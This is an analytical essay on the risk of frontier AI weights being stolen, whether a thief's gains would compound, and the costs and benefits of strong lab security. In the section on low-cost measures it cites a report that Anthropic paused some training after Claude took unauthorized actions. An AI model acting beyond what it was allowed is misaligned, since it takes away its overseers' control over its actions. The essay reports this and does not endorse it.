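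The 23 months is best read as the time by which something the model leaves out has to take over, since nobody expects software to be infinitely good by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and although a laboratory can keep improving a finished model without retraining it, each round still takes some time. Ord also showed that growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity on any particular date. Software could still be hundreds or thousands of times better by the end of the 23 months.

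### What the thief's chips allow

A thief gets the owner's software but not the owner's chips. When AI does the research, effort is the number of chips multiplied by A, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power λ. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, λ is also 1.2. A thief with a fifth of the owner's chips then starts at 0.2^1.2, or about 15%, of the owner's speed, and needs 21 months for a doubling that takes the owner three months.

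The next table shows how long gains take to run away at r = 1.2, starting from the owner's software. The last column assumes everyone's chips double every seven months, which is about how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Chips, compared with the owner's | Starting speed | Time to run away, fixed chips | Time to run away, growing chips |
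|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 23 months | 11 months |
| Half | 44% | 4.4 years | 17 months |
| A fifth | 15% | 13 years | 25 months |
| A tenth | 6% | 31 years | 32 months |

A thief with a fifth of the chips can't overtake an owner that keeps working at full speed. In both columns, the thief has barely finished its first doubling when the owner's gains run away. If gains compound, a theft could therefore do much less damage than the earlier worked example assumed. If the damage were 100 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would rise from 1.4% to 17%.

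But the owner may not keep working at full speed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. An owner that slowed to a seventh of its full speed would not extend its lead over this thief, and a thief nobody knows about wouldn't be part of any such agreement.

The thief can also steal again. With fixed chips, the owner's software improves about 38-fold in the first year, an improvement that would take the thief about seven years. A second theft would give the thief that improvement at once. For a thief short of chips, later thefts are worth far more than the first, so an owner whose gains are compounding has more reason to protect each new model than the one before.

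Chip export rules limit the advanced chips a rival country can buy, so they directly affect how fast a thief can progress. In the table, cutting the thief's starting share from half to a fifth delays the runaway by only eight months if its chip stock keeps growing as fast as everyone else's. Stopping that growth delays it by 11 years. Slowing the growth of a rival's stock for years therefore matters much more than reducing its size on the day of the theft. The effect of real rules would fall between the table's two columns, because a rival can make some chips itself. A rival government could also raise its share by pooling several companies' chips for one research programme.

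The 15% figure depends on λ. Ord assumes that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers duplicate work. With λ at 1 and β lowered to keep r at 1.2, the thief progresses at 20% of the owner's speed. With λ at 0.5, it progresses at 45%, because the owner, with five times as many AI researchers, then gets less out of the extra ones. If gains fade, with r at 0.7 and β at 1, the thief progresses at 32% of the owner's speed. After a year, its software is 2.4 times as good as the stolen model's, while the owner's is nearly nine times as good.

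### Published estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who fitted the growth model to past progress in three subfields of AI research. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range lies entirely above 1, the value below which gains fade.

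Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that after about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress, but duplicated work should make the gain less than tenfold. The most likely explanation is that laboratories' computing power grew enormously over the same years, and the method wrongly attributes some of the resulting progress to researchers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computation but fairly small ones otherwise. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if computing power stayed fixed or grew slowly, as it roughly would for a thief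 under export rules.

Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and better tools for the model to use. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although one brilliant researcher may find what any number of mediocre ones would miss. If better models are like better researchers, each improvement adds more research effort than these estimates count.

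Cunningham and colleagues got a value of about 1 by a different method. They compared an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year with the growth in research staff and experimental chips, each of which also roughly triples. Their result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3 to 10 times a year, and at 10 the value would be about 2.1.

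Their ratio also counts chips as part of research effort, but a stolen model adds only researchers. If the return on researchers and chips together is about 1, the return on researchers alone must be lower, so gains would fade.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, are more confident that gains could compound. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates research. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how fast and how far such an explosion would go. Their model also includes the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of what software can do, because r must eventually fall below 1. An earlier survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that the returns to research might be high enough for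 runaway growth, but that the evidence was mixed across fields.

These estimates are too rough to show whether r is above or below 1. A value slightly above 1 fits the data about as well as one slightly below, so it is hard to dismiss compounding as a remote possibility.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The growth model treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. Even a thief with few chips could run plenty of AI researchers, but it would lack the chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If a model as good as a top researcher needed no more computation per token than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million people, give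 or take a factor of ten. A thief with a fifth of the chips could do the work of about four million, or fewer if each answer takes as much computation as Ord expects.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for chips. If they can, better-designed experiments make up for running fewer of them, and whether gains compound still depends on whether r is above 1. If they can't, the number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. Gains would then compound only if improvements got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

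Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying many more chips per researcher is treating the two as substitutes. They expressed the result as an elasticity, where a value above 1 means that researchers and chips can replace each other fairly easily, and zero means that they can't at all.

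The first version of their model gave an estimate of 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. The second version assumed that only the number of experiments close in size to the leading models matters, and those experiments get more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper. Its estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would all but rule out an explosion.

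Neither version is reliable enough to decide the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the chips each company used in research, so they assumed the amount was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say the second version could be badly wrong if it changed over the years.

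Chan and colleagues also leave the question open. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller experiments, and a large AI workforce might improve these predictions. But small experiments may not reveal methods that work only in the largest models. More efficient software doesn't remove the compute bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for the final training run and the experiments by the same proportion.

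The dispute over whether experiments need more chips matters more to the thief than to the owner. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that, in the main stage of training, algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year for models near the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms don't help a laboratory that has too few chips to use them. If experiments do need more chips, the owner's gains and the thief's would both fade, but a thief with fewer chips would reach its limit sooner.

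A thief would also need people to do whatever the stolen model can't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that lets it take over tasks only humans could do before. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks left to humans limit what even a large number of cheap AI researchers can achieve. It leaves out the chip bottleneck. A rival with strong researchers of its own could do the tasks the stolen model can't, while a rival that relied on the model alone would stall at the first task it did badly.

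### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from the years before AI did much research. Anthropic has since published figures on its own work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

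Anthropic also tested whether Claude could do research in addition to writing code. When told to speed up a program that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. In 129 sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

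These numbers show that Claude does much of the work, but they are a weaker guide to how much faster the research goes. Anthropic acknowledged that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and that the true speed-up in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) calculated that if researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive. The gain is smaller if the rest of the work depends heavily on people. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted the fourfold figure, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6 times. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*,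 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's account.

Faster coding speeds up research only until another step holds it back. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff using the newest models come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that progress becomes self-sustaining once each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, the gain was about 9% a point, while Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 times implies about 3%. Reaching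 the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold rise.

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was improving quickly, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining but might soon become so.

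In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei was preparing to sell shares, which gave him a motive to say this, but he said it to argue for slowing down, and he had internal data that outsiders lacked.

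METR checked the claim by sending staff to work at Anthropic from August to October. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The speedup was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

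That is strong evidence that AI has sped up AI research, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. Even if the gains fade, the pace would jump when AI takes over more of the work and slow only later. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the pace keeps rising while chips and staff stay constant, but Anthropic has been adding chips.

A new method can also look like compounding if it speeds up progress for a while without making the next advance come sooner. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

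Gains could also compound in some skills and not others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with rapid progress in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress elsewhere. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly perfects the parts of training it is good at, and then the other parts limit progress. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can be made at most twice as fast. A thief might therefore get much better at writing software, and perhaps at hacking, without getting better at everything a government would want.

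### Forecasts, and how they differ from p

Forecasters have mostly estimated something other than what the break-even formula requires. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a pilot study of experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

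In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast was about automation, and a model could train its successor without the gains compounding.

In 2025, it was fair to say that most forecasters didn't expect a large acceleration by 2029. The stronger claim that most of them expect the boost to fade was never well supported, because a forecaster who doesn't expect a large acceleration by 2029 may still expect compounding gains in 2032. The pilot study is also out of date. METR had measured about a doubling in Anthropic's pace by October 2026, and nobody appears to have asked a comparable group the same question since.

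In the break-even formula, p is the chance that a thief's gains compound, given that the thief has already stolen a research-automating model. A forecast of an intelligence explosion by a given year combines the chance that someone builds such a model by then with the chance that its gains then compound. Suppose a forecaster puts this combined chance at 20%. Their p is 50% if they think a research-automating model is 40% likely to exist by then, and 25% if they think it is 80% likely. A low forecast can therefore go with a high p, especially for someone who expects automation to come late.

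Forecasts are also about the first company to get there, which will usually have more chips than a thief. Someone applying such a forecast to a theft should allow for the thief's shortage of chips by lowering either p or the estimated damage from a theft whose gains compound, but not both, since that would count the shortage twice.

On the evidence so far, a p below about 10% is hard to defend for the owner of a model that can automate research. The central estimates of r are mostly at or above 1, and the pace of research has roughly doubled at the company whose records METR examined. A p above 50% requires confidence that researchers can largely replace chips, and the only direct measurement gives evidence both for and against this. For a thief limited to a fifth of the owner's chips, a p of a few per cent is reasonable if "compounding" means running away within about a decade, since the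 thief in the example would need 13 years. If the thief's chips keep growing with everyone else's, it would need only about two years, and its p should be close to the owner's.

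## What strong protection costs and who pays

The break-even formula also needs a figure for C, the cost of strong protection. C includes money, slower research, and the loss of help from people the companies shut out. The money is the easiest part to estimate and probably the smallest. Brundage argues that security burdens AI companies mainly by slowing them down, more than by requiring staff and equipment.

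### Money

Public estimates of what SL4 or SL5 would cost are few and rough. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, while RAND estimated that a proof-of-concept facility would cost $37–50 million. These estimates cover different things, so they don't conflict, but neither gives the cost of a secure site big enough to train a leading model.

Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, or $8.5 billion in total. RAND's demonstration site would cost less than 1% of that. If strong protection made the whole gigawatt site 10% more expensive, the company would pay an extra $850 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune in October.

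Ladish's figure, a third of total spending, would be a heavier burden. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computation in 2025, and a company whose other costs came to that much would need to spend another $3.4 billion a year on security. The share should fall as companies grow, because vetting staff and writing secure software cost much the same for a large cluster as for a small one. But some costs grow with the number of chips. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want every rack that handles the most sensitive models to have its own shielding, so that nobody can read secrets from its electromagnetic emissions.

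Delays and shutdowns also cost money. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than 5% of its value. At that rate, a three-month delay for secure construction would cost roughly $125 million. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain a break-in. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt site costs about $23 million a day even when idle, so a security team would need good evidence before shutting one down.

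IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, adds that security is cheaper to build into a new site than to retrofit, and that some features can't be retrofitted. The industry is building faster than ever, so each year of delay leaves companies with more sites that are expensive to secure.

### How isolation slows research

The draft SL5 standard has the strictest version of each measure on Rosen's list (isolated networks, tighter control over suppliers and narrower access), which makes it easier to see what would take time.

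Thiergart and colleagues propose cutting the whole research network off from the internet. Anything from outside, including training data and software, would wait in a separate staging area until it passed automated screening, and a person would review whatever the screening flagged. Researchers used to installing a new software package in seconds would have to wait for it.

The computers that hold the weights would sit in a stricter inner zone, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run. The standard bans interactive coding there, so a researcher couldn't type a command, look at the result and type another. This would seriously inconvenience people who adjust finished models or study their internals, since both jobs need direct access to the weights. Each inner zone would also have to fit on one site, and large transfers between zones would travel on encrypted drives,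 so companies might have to stop spreading one training run over several data centres. The standard suggests exchanging updates once a day by carrying drives between sites, but calls the idea speculative.

The slowdown depends mostly on how much research has to happen inside the inner zone. Suppose, for illustration, that work there takes three times as long as it does now and other work is unaffected. If 10% of research needs the inner zone, the company works at 83% of its former pace, and if 3% does, it works at 94%. Maintaining 90% of the former pace, Aschenbrenner's figure, would require keeping the share below about 6%. The Task Force's design is meant to keep the share low by letting AI models run their experiments on confined machines outside the inner zone, without full human review of the code.

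That exception will become more important as AI does more of the research. If an AI researcher works fifty times as fast as a person, it loses fifty hours of human-speed work for every hour it waits for a human signature. A rule that is mildly irritating today could create the slowest step in an automated laboratory.

Stricter purchasing would slow research because the company would get fewer chips, or get them later. A company following the standard would test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, inspect parts for tampering and check its suppliers' suppliers. It might also have to turn down computing power from a provider with poor security. If experiments are limited by chips, this could slow research more than all the inconvenience to researchers would.

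Restrictions on staff also slow work. Under the standard, two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be in the secure areas at all times and escort everyone else. Staff with less access would have to ask someone else to do things they now do themselves. Brundage notes that employees already get annoyed when asked to use a company phone.

OpenAI has tried milder versions of these measures. By July 2025 it had restricted the sharing of code, data and even conversations between teams on projects such as its reasoning model o1, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It had also blocked internet connections by default and taken parts of its infrastructure off outside networks completely. OpenAI has kept releasing models quickly, so a company can clearly adopt some isolation and still move fast, but outsiders can't tell how much faster OpenAI would have moved without it.

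### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a company giving up speed for security. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

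*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company used the time to move more than 100 technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computer clusters that should make its models harder to steal.

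The company kept selling its existing models, including two it had released on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". OpenAI and Google kept updating their own models.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called the six-week pause "substantial" because leads in AI are short. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about 17% of an eight-month lead. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its forecasting model to estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He concedes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must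 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the model slightly understates the delay.

Both figures could be roughly right, because Amodei was talking about one model's schedule and Lifland about when AI research in general reaches a dangerous point. A late training run slows overall progress less if researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime and use them when the run starts.

The gap between the estimates is large enough to change the decision. Suppose a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. Security work that shortens the lead by six weeks is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 17 percentage points. If it shortens the lead by three days, a reduction of just over one point is enough.

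This case doesn't show how much time and staff weight security alone required, because the same weeks and reassigned staff also went to alignment. If Anthropic would have paused for alignment anyway, the security work added almost no delay. If it would otherwise have started in November, the security work caused the whole six-week delay. Anthropic has also accepted delays that had little to do with theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused general releases of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

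The two critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiations with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the delay was cheap, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and reports had just appeared that Anthropic would soon publish research on breaking encryption.

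Lifland's other estimates suggest that delaying every model would set companies back far more than a single pause. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on improving later ones. If it kept this up while AI research became automated, Lifland estimates that full automation would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, but a security rule that held up each new model for two weeks should cause about the same delay. Companies can therefore accept a one-off pause to build secure clusters more easily than a clearance process that holds up every model afterwards.

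### Losing foreign staff

In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order seems to have affected far more than foreign users. Wallis (2026, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*) described it as an order to shut off access and disable the models, and The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's year also describes the White House shutting everything down. One plausible reason is that a company can't easily check the citizenship of every user.

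The restriction probably lasted about a month. The United States had lifted its export controls on the Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 17 July 2026).

The order restricted who could use the models, so it isn't a direct test of protection against theft, and it lasted so briefly that any effect on research is hard to measure. Taken literally, though, "all foreign nationals" includes Anthropic's own researchers. American export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, with an exception for permanent residents. A government that wanted strong protection quickly could also restrict access by nationality.

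Brundage, who rules out security clearances for everyone, warns that some extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. MacroPolo, a former Paulson Institute research group, found that about as many of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China as in the United States.

Excluding these researchers could also help rivals directly. Someone who loses access may leave for a competitor, possibly one abroad, and take what they know about building models with them. Limiting access by role avoids most of this. Few researchers of any nationality need direct access to the weights, so a company can restrict that small group without excluding the rest.

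### What secrecy cost in wartime

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of research under extreme secrecy. Its military head, Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman, who ran a group doing calculations on punch-card machines at Los Alamos, described the effect in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The group's young technicians solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked nights, and solved nine problems in three months.

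A ninefold gain is far more than anyone should expect from lifting secrecy in general. The figure comes from one man's recollection of one small group, which would have improved with practice anyway. But the explanation is believable, because people who don't know the purpose of their work can't suggest a better way to do it.

Los Alamos compromised by putting its fence around the whole site. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let the scientists inside discuss the project freely at a regular colloquium. The SL5 draft standard similarly puts a hard outer boundary around a research network where people can still work together. The compromise at Los Alamos left the project exposed to spies inside the fence, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

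The costs of secrecy have been measured better for wartime patents. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. Companies that received these orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. Secrecy kept the technology out of public view, but it also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them.

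These harms came from hiding ideas, which weight security mostly doesn't do. An engineer who can't copy a model's weights can still know what the model is for and discuss how to improve it. Gross's findings also depend partly on inventors losing the chance to publish and sell their work, whereas leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. The wartime evidence is therefore a serious warning against compartmentalising algorithmic secrets, but a much weaker one against guarding weights.

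### Measures that cost little speed

Companies can strengthen security considerably before they need measures that seriously slow research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which delays only jobs that need an exception. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that from April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features and had to meet security criteria before resuming. Anthropic gave up some products but spared most of its research, although it also assigned some pretraining researchers to security work.

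The table lists measures roughly in order of how much research they slow. The order is a judgement, since nobody has published a comparison.

| Measure | What it slows |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights, with direct access for only a few people | A handful of staff; everyone else uses the model through software |
| Approval from two people before anyone moves weights | Rare operations |
| No outbound internet traffic by default | Jobs that need an exception |
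| Fixing known weaknesses | Whatever the reassigned engineers were doing before |
| Only signed code near the weights | Adjusting models and studying their internals |
| No outside network connection at all | Any work that uses outside software or data |
| Excluding staff by nationality | Everyone who loses colleagues |

The first four suit a company that wants to get from SL3 towards SL4 without falling behind. Some security measures even save time. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for everything and is safer and easier than many passwords. Better tools could make the stricter measures less burdensome too, but nobody will know by how much until companies test them.

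### Why a company spends too little

A company that adopts strong protection pays for all of it but would bear only part of the damage from a theft. The IAPS report concludes that private companies are therefore likely to underinvest, since some of the harm falls on national security and competitors. Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a theft, users and national security can suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation. Companies also have a lot of freedom to keep breaches private. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

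The company also overcounts the cost. When one company slows down, some of its customers go to competitors, which is a loss to the company but mostly a transfer for the country. In the earlier example, the company's break-even probability was 17% because it suffered only a tenth of the damage from a compounding theft.

Suppose strong protection costs the company 10, and 6 of that is business lost to other American companies. The country's cost is then 4, or about 13 per theft prevented. A theft whose gain fades does 20 in damage, so the country should want strong protection even if compounding is impossible. The company should still refuse it unless it thinks the chance of compounding is above 17%. If some of that business goes to Chinese companies instead, the country's cost rises closer to the company's.

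Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes act against this incentive. Shortly before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone for six weeks. But a company can cut a voluntary delay short when a competitor releases something better.

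### Mandates, subsidies and government help

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and former head of intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She also saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, Faisal reports.

A security mandate would stop a careful company from losing customers to less careful American ones, so the remaining drawback is a smaller lead over China. With a lead of eight months, the US could accept a rule that slowed every company by 5%, which would lose about 18 days of progress a year, but not one that slowed them by 30%, which would lose more than three months a year.

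The government would also need a standard to enforce. The IAPS report found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and proposed starting with current best practice and working up to protection against states. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of guidance for such sites. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the NIST draft as a threat analysis with basic recommendations. The SL5 Task Force's draft goes much further but still leaves large questions open. A mandate written today could reasonably require the cheaper measures in the table, but it would be too early to require the most expensive ones.

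Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make companies assess risks, including security risks, whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model. The government could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. Weight security should be easier to judge than alignment, since an agency can hire skilled attackers and see whether they get in. But keeping out hired attackers is little evidence that a company could keep out a state with several years and $1 billion.

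Legal liability would also narrow the gap by making companies pay for harm to outsiders when they fail to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, and Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own. It is especially weak against theft by a state, because the victims may never learn that a stolen model was involved, and nobody can sue over a lost military lead.

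Subsidies make the most sense for work that helps every company. The IAPS report recommends that governments fund research on protecting AI chips against attackers who read their emissions, securing hardware supply chains and stopping weights from leaving data centres. Brundage also suggests tax credits for chip makers. Governments have much less reason to pay for one company's guards and buildings. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in November, and a subsidy wouldn't recover the research time it loses to security measures.

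Only a government can provide some other kinds of help. According to Mehta, Rosen wants companies to get specialised expertise and classified assessments of the threats they face. Thiergart and colleagues think that private background checks are inherently limited and may not be enough against a state that recruits or plants insiders, so companies might need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet staff properly. But American security clearances generally go only to citizens, while a company's own checks can cover anyone it employs. If the government offers its vetting on the usual terms, a company would be better protected against spies, but some of the foreign researchers it needs most would lose access.

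## How much theft strong protection would prevent

In the break-even formula, d is how much strong protection lowers the chance of theft. The worked example set d at 0.3 without any evidence. Nobody has measured it, because the states most likely to succeed at theft don't publish their results and the companies may not know when a model has been stolen. The available evidence is expert opinion, some arithmetic about insiders and layers of defense, and recent tests of AI models as attackers.

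### What the experts judged

RAND compiled feasibility scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for 38 ways of stealing weights. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND then showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and brought them together in workshops. Because some experts answered in words or ranges, the final scores are a "center of mass" of opinion and not true averages. RAND overrode an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's claim. The scores are careful judgements by well-informed people, but they are not based on measured success rates.

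The scores also don't measure d, the difference between a company at SL3 and the same company at SL4 or SL5. The experts imagined an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. That is still a sensible way to decide which defences belong at which level.

Famous breaches don't show how often strong security prevents theft either, because failed attempts usually don't become public. The interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how a Russian espionage group got into more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. This shows that heavy spending on security doesn't guarantee safety.

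RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. On either view, going beyond SL3 would add little protection, so the case for strong protection depends on the truth lying somewhere in between. The experts also disagreed about particular measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave, which Brundage's plan relies on. Some thought these limits were incredibly useful, and others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work.

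RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it expected companies to need help from the national security community. In its 2026 study of secure data centres, RAND was more optimistic, but only about sites that run finished models. For a laboratory that is still training and changing its model, any large reduction in the risk of theft by a top state depends on tools and working practices that nobody has yet proved at that scale.

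### Layers and insiders

RAND's lists call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers really are independent, the chance of theft is the chance of getting past one layer raised to the power of the number of layers. The chances in the left-hand column below are invented.

| Attacker's chance against each layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
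|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
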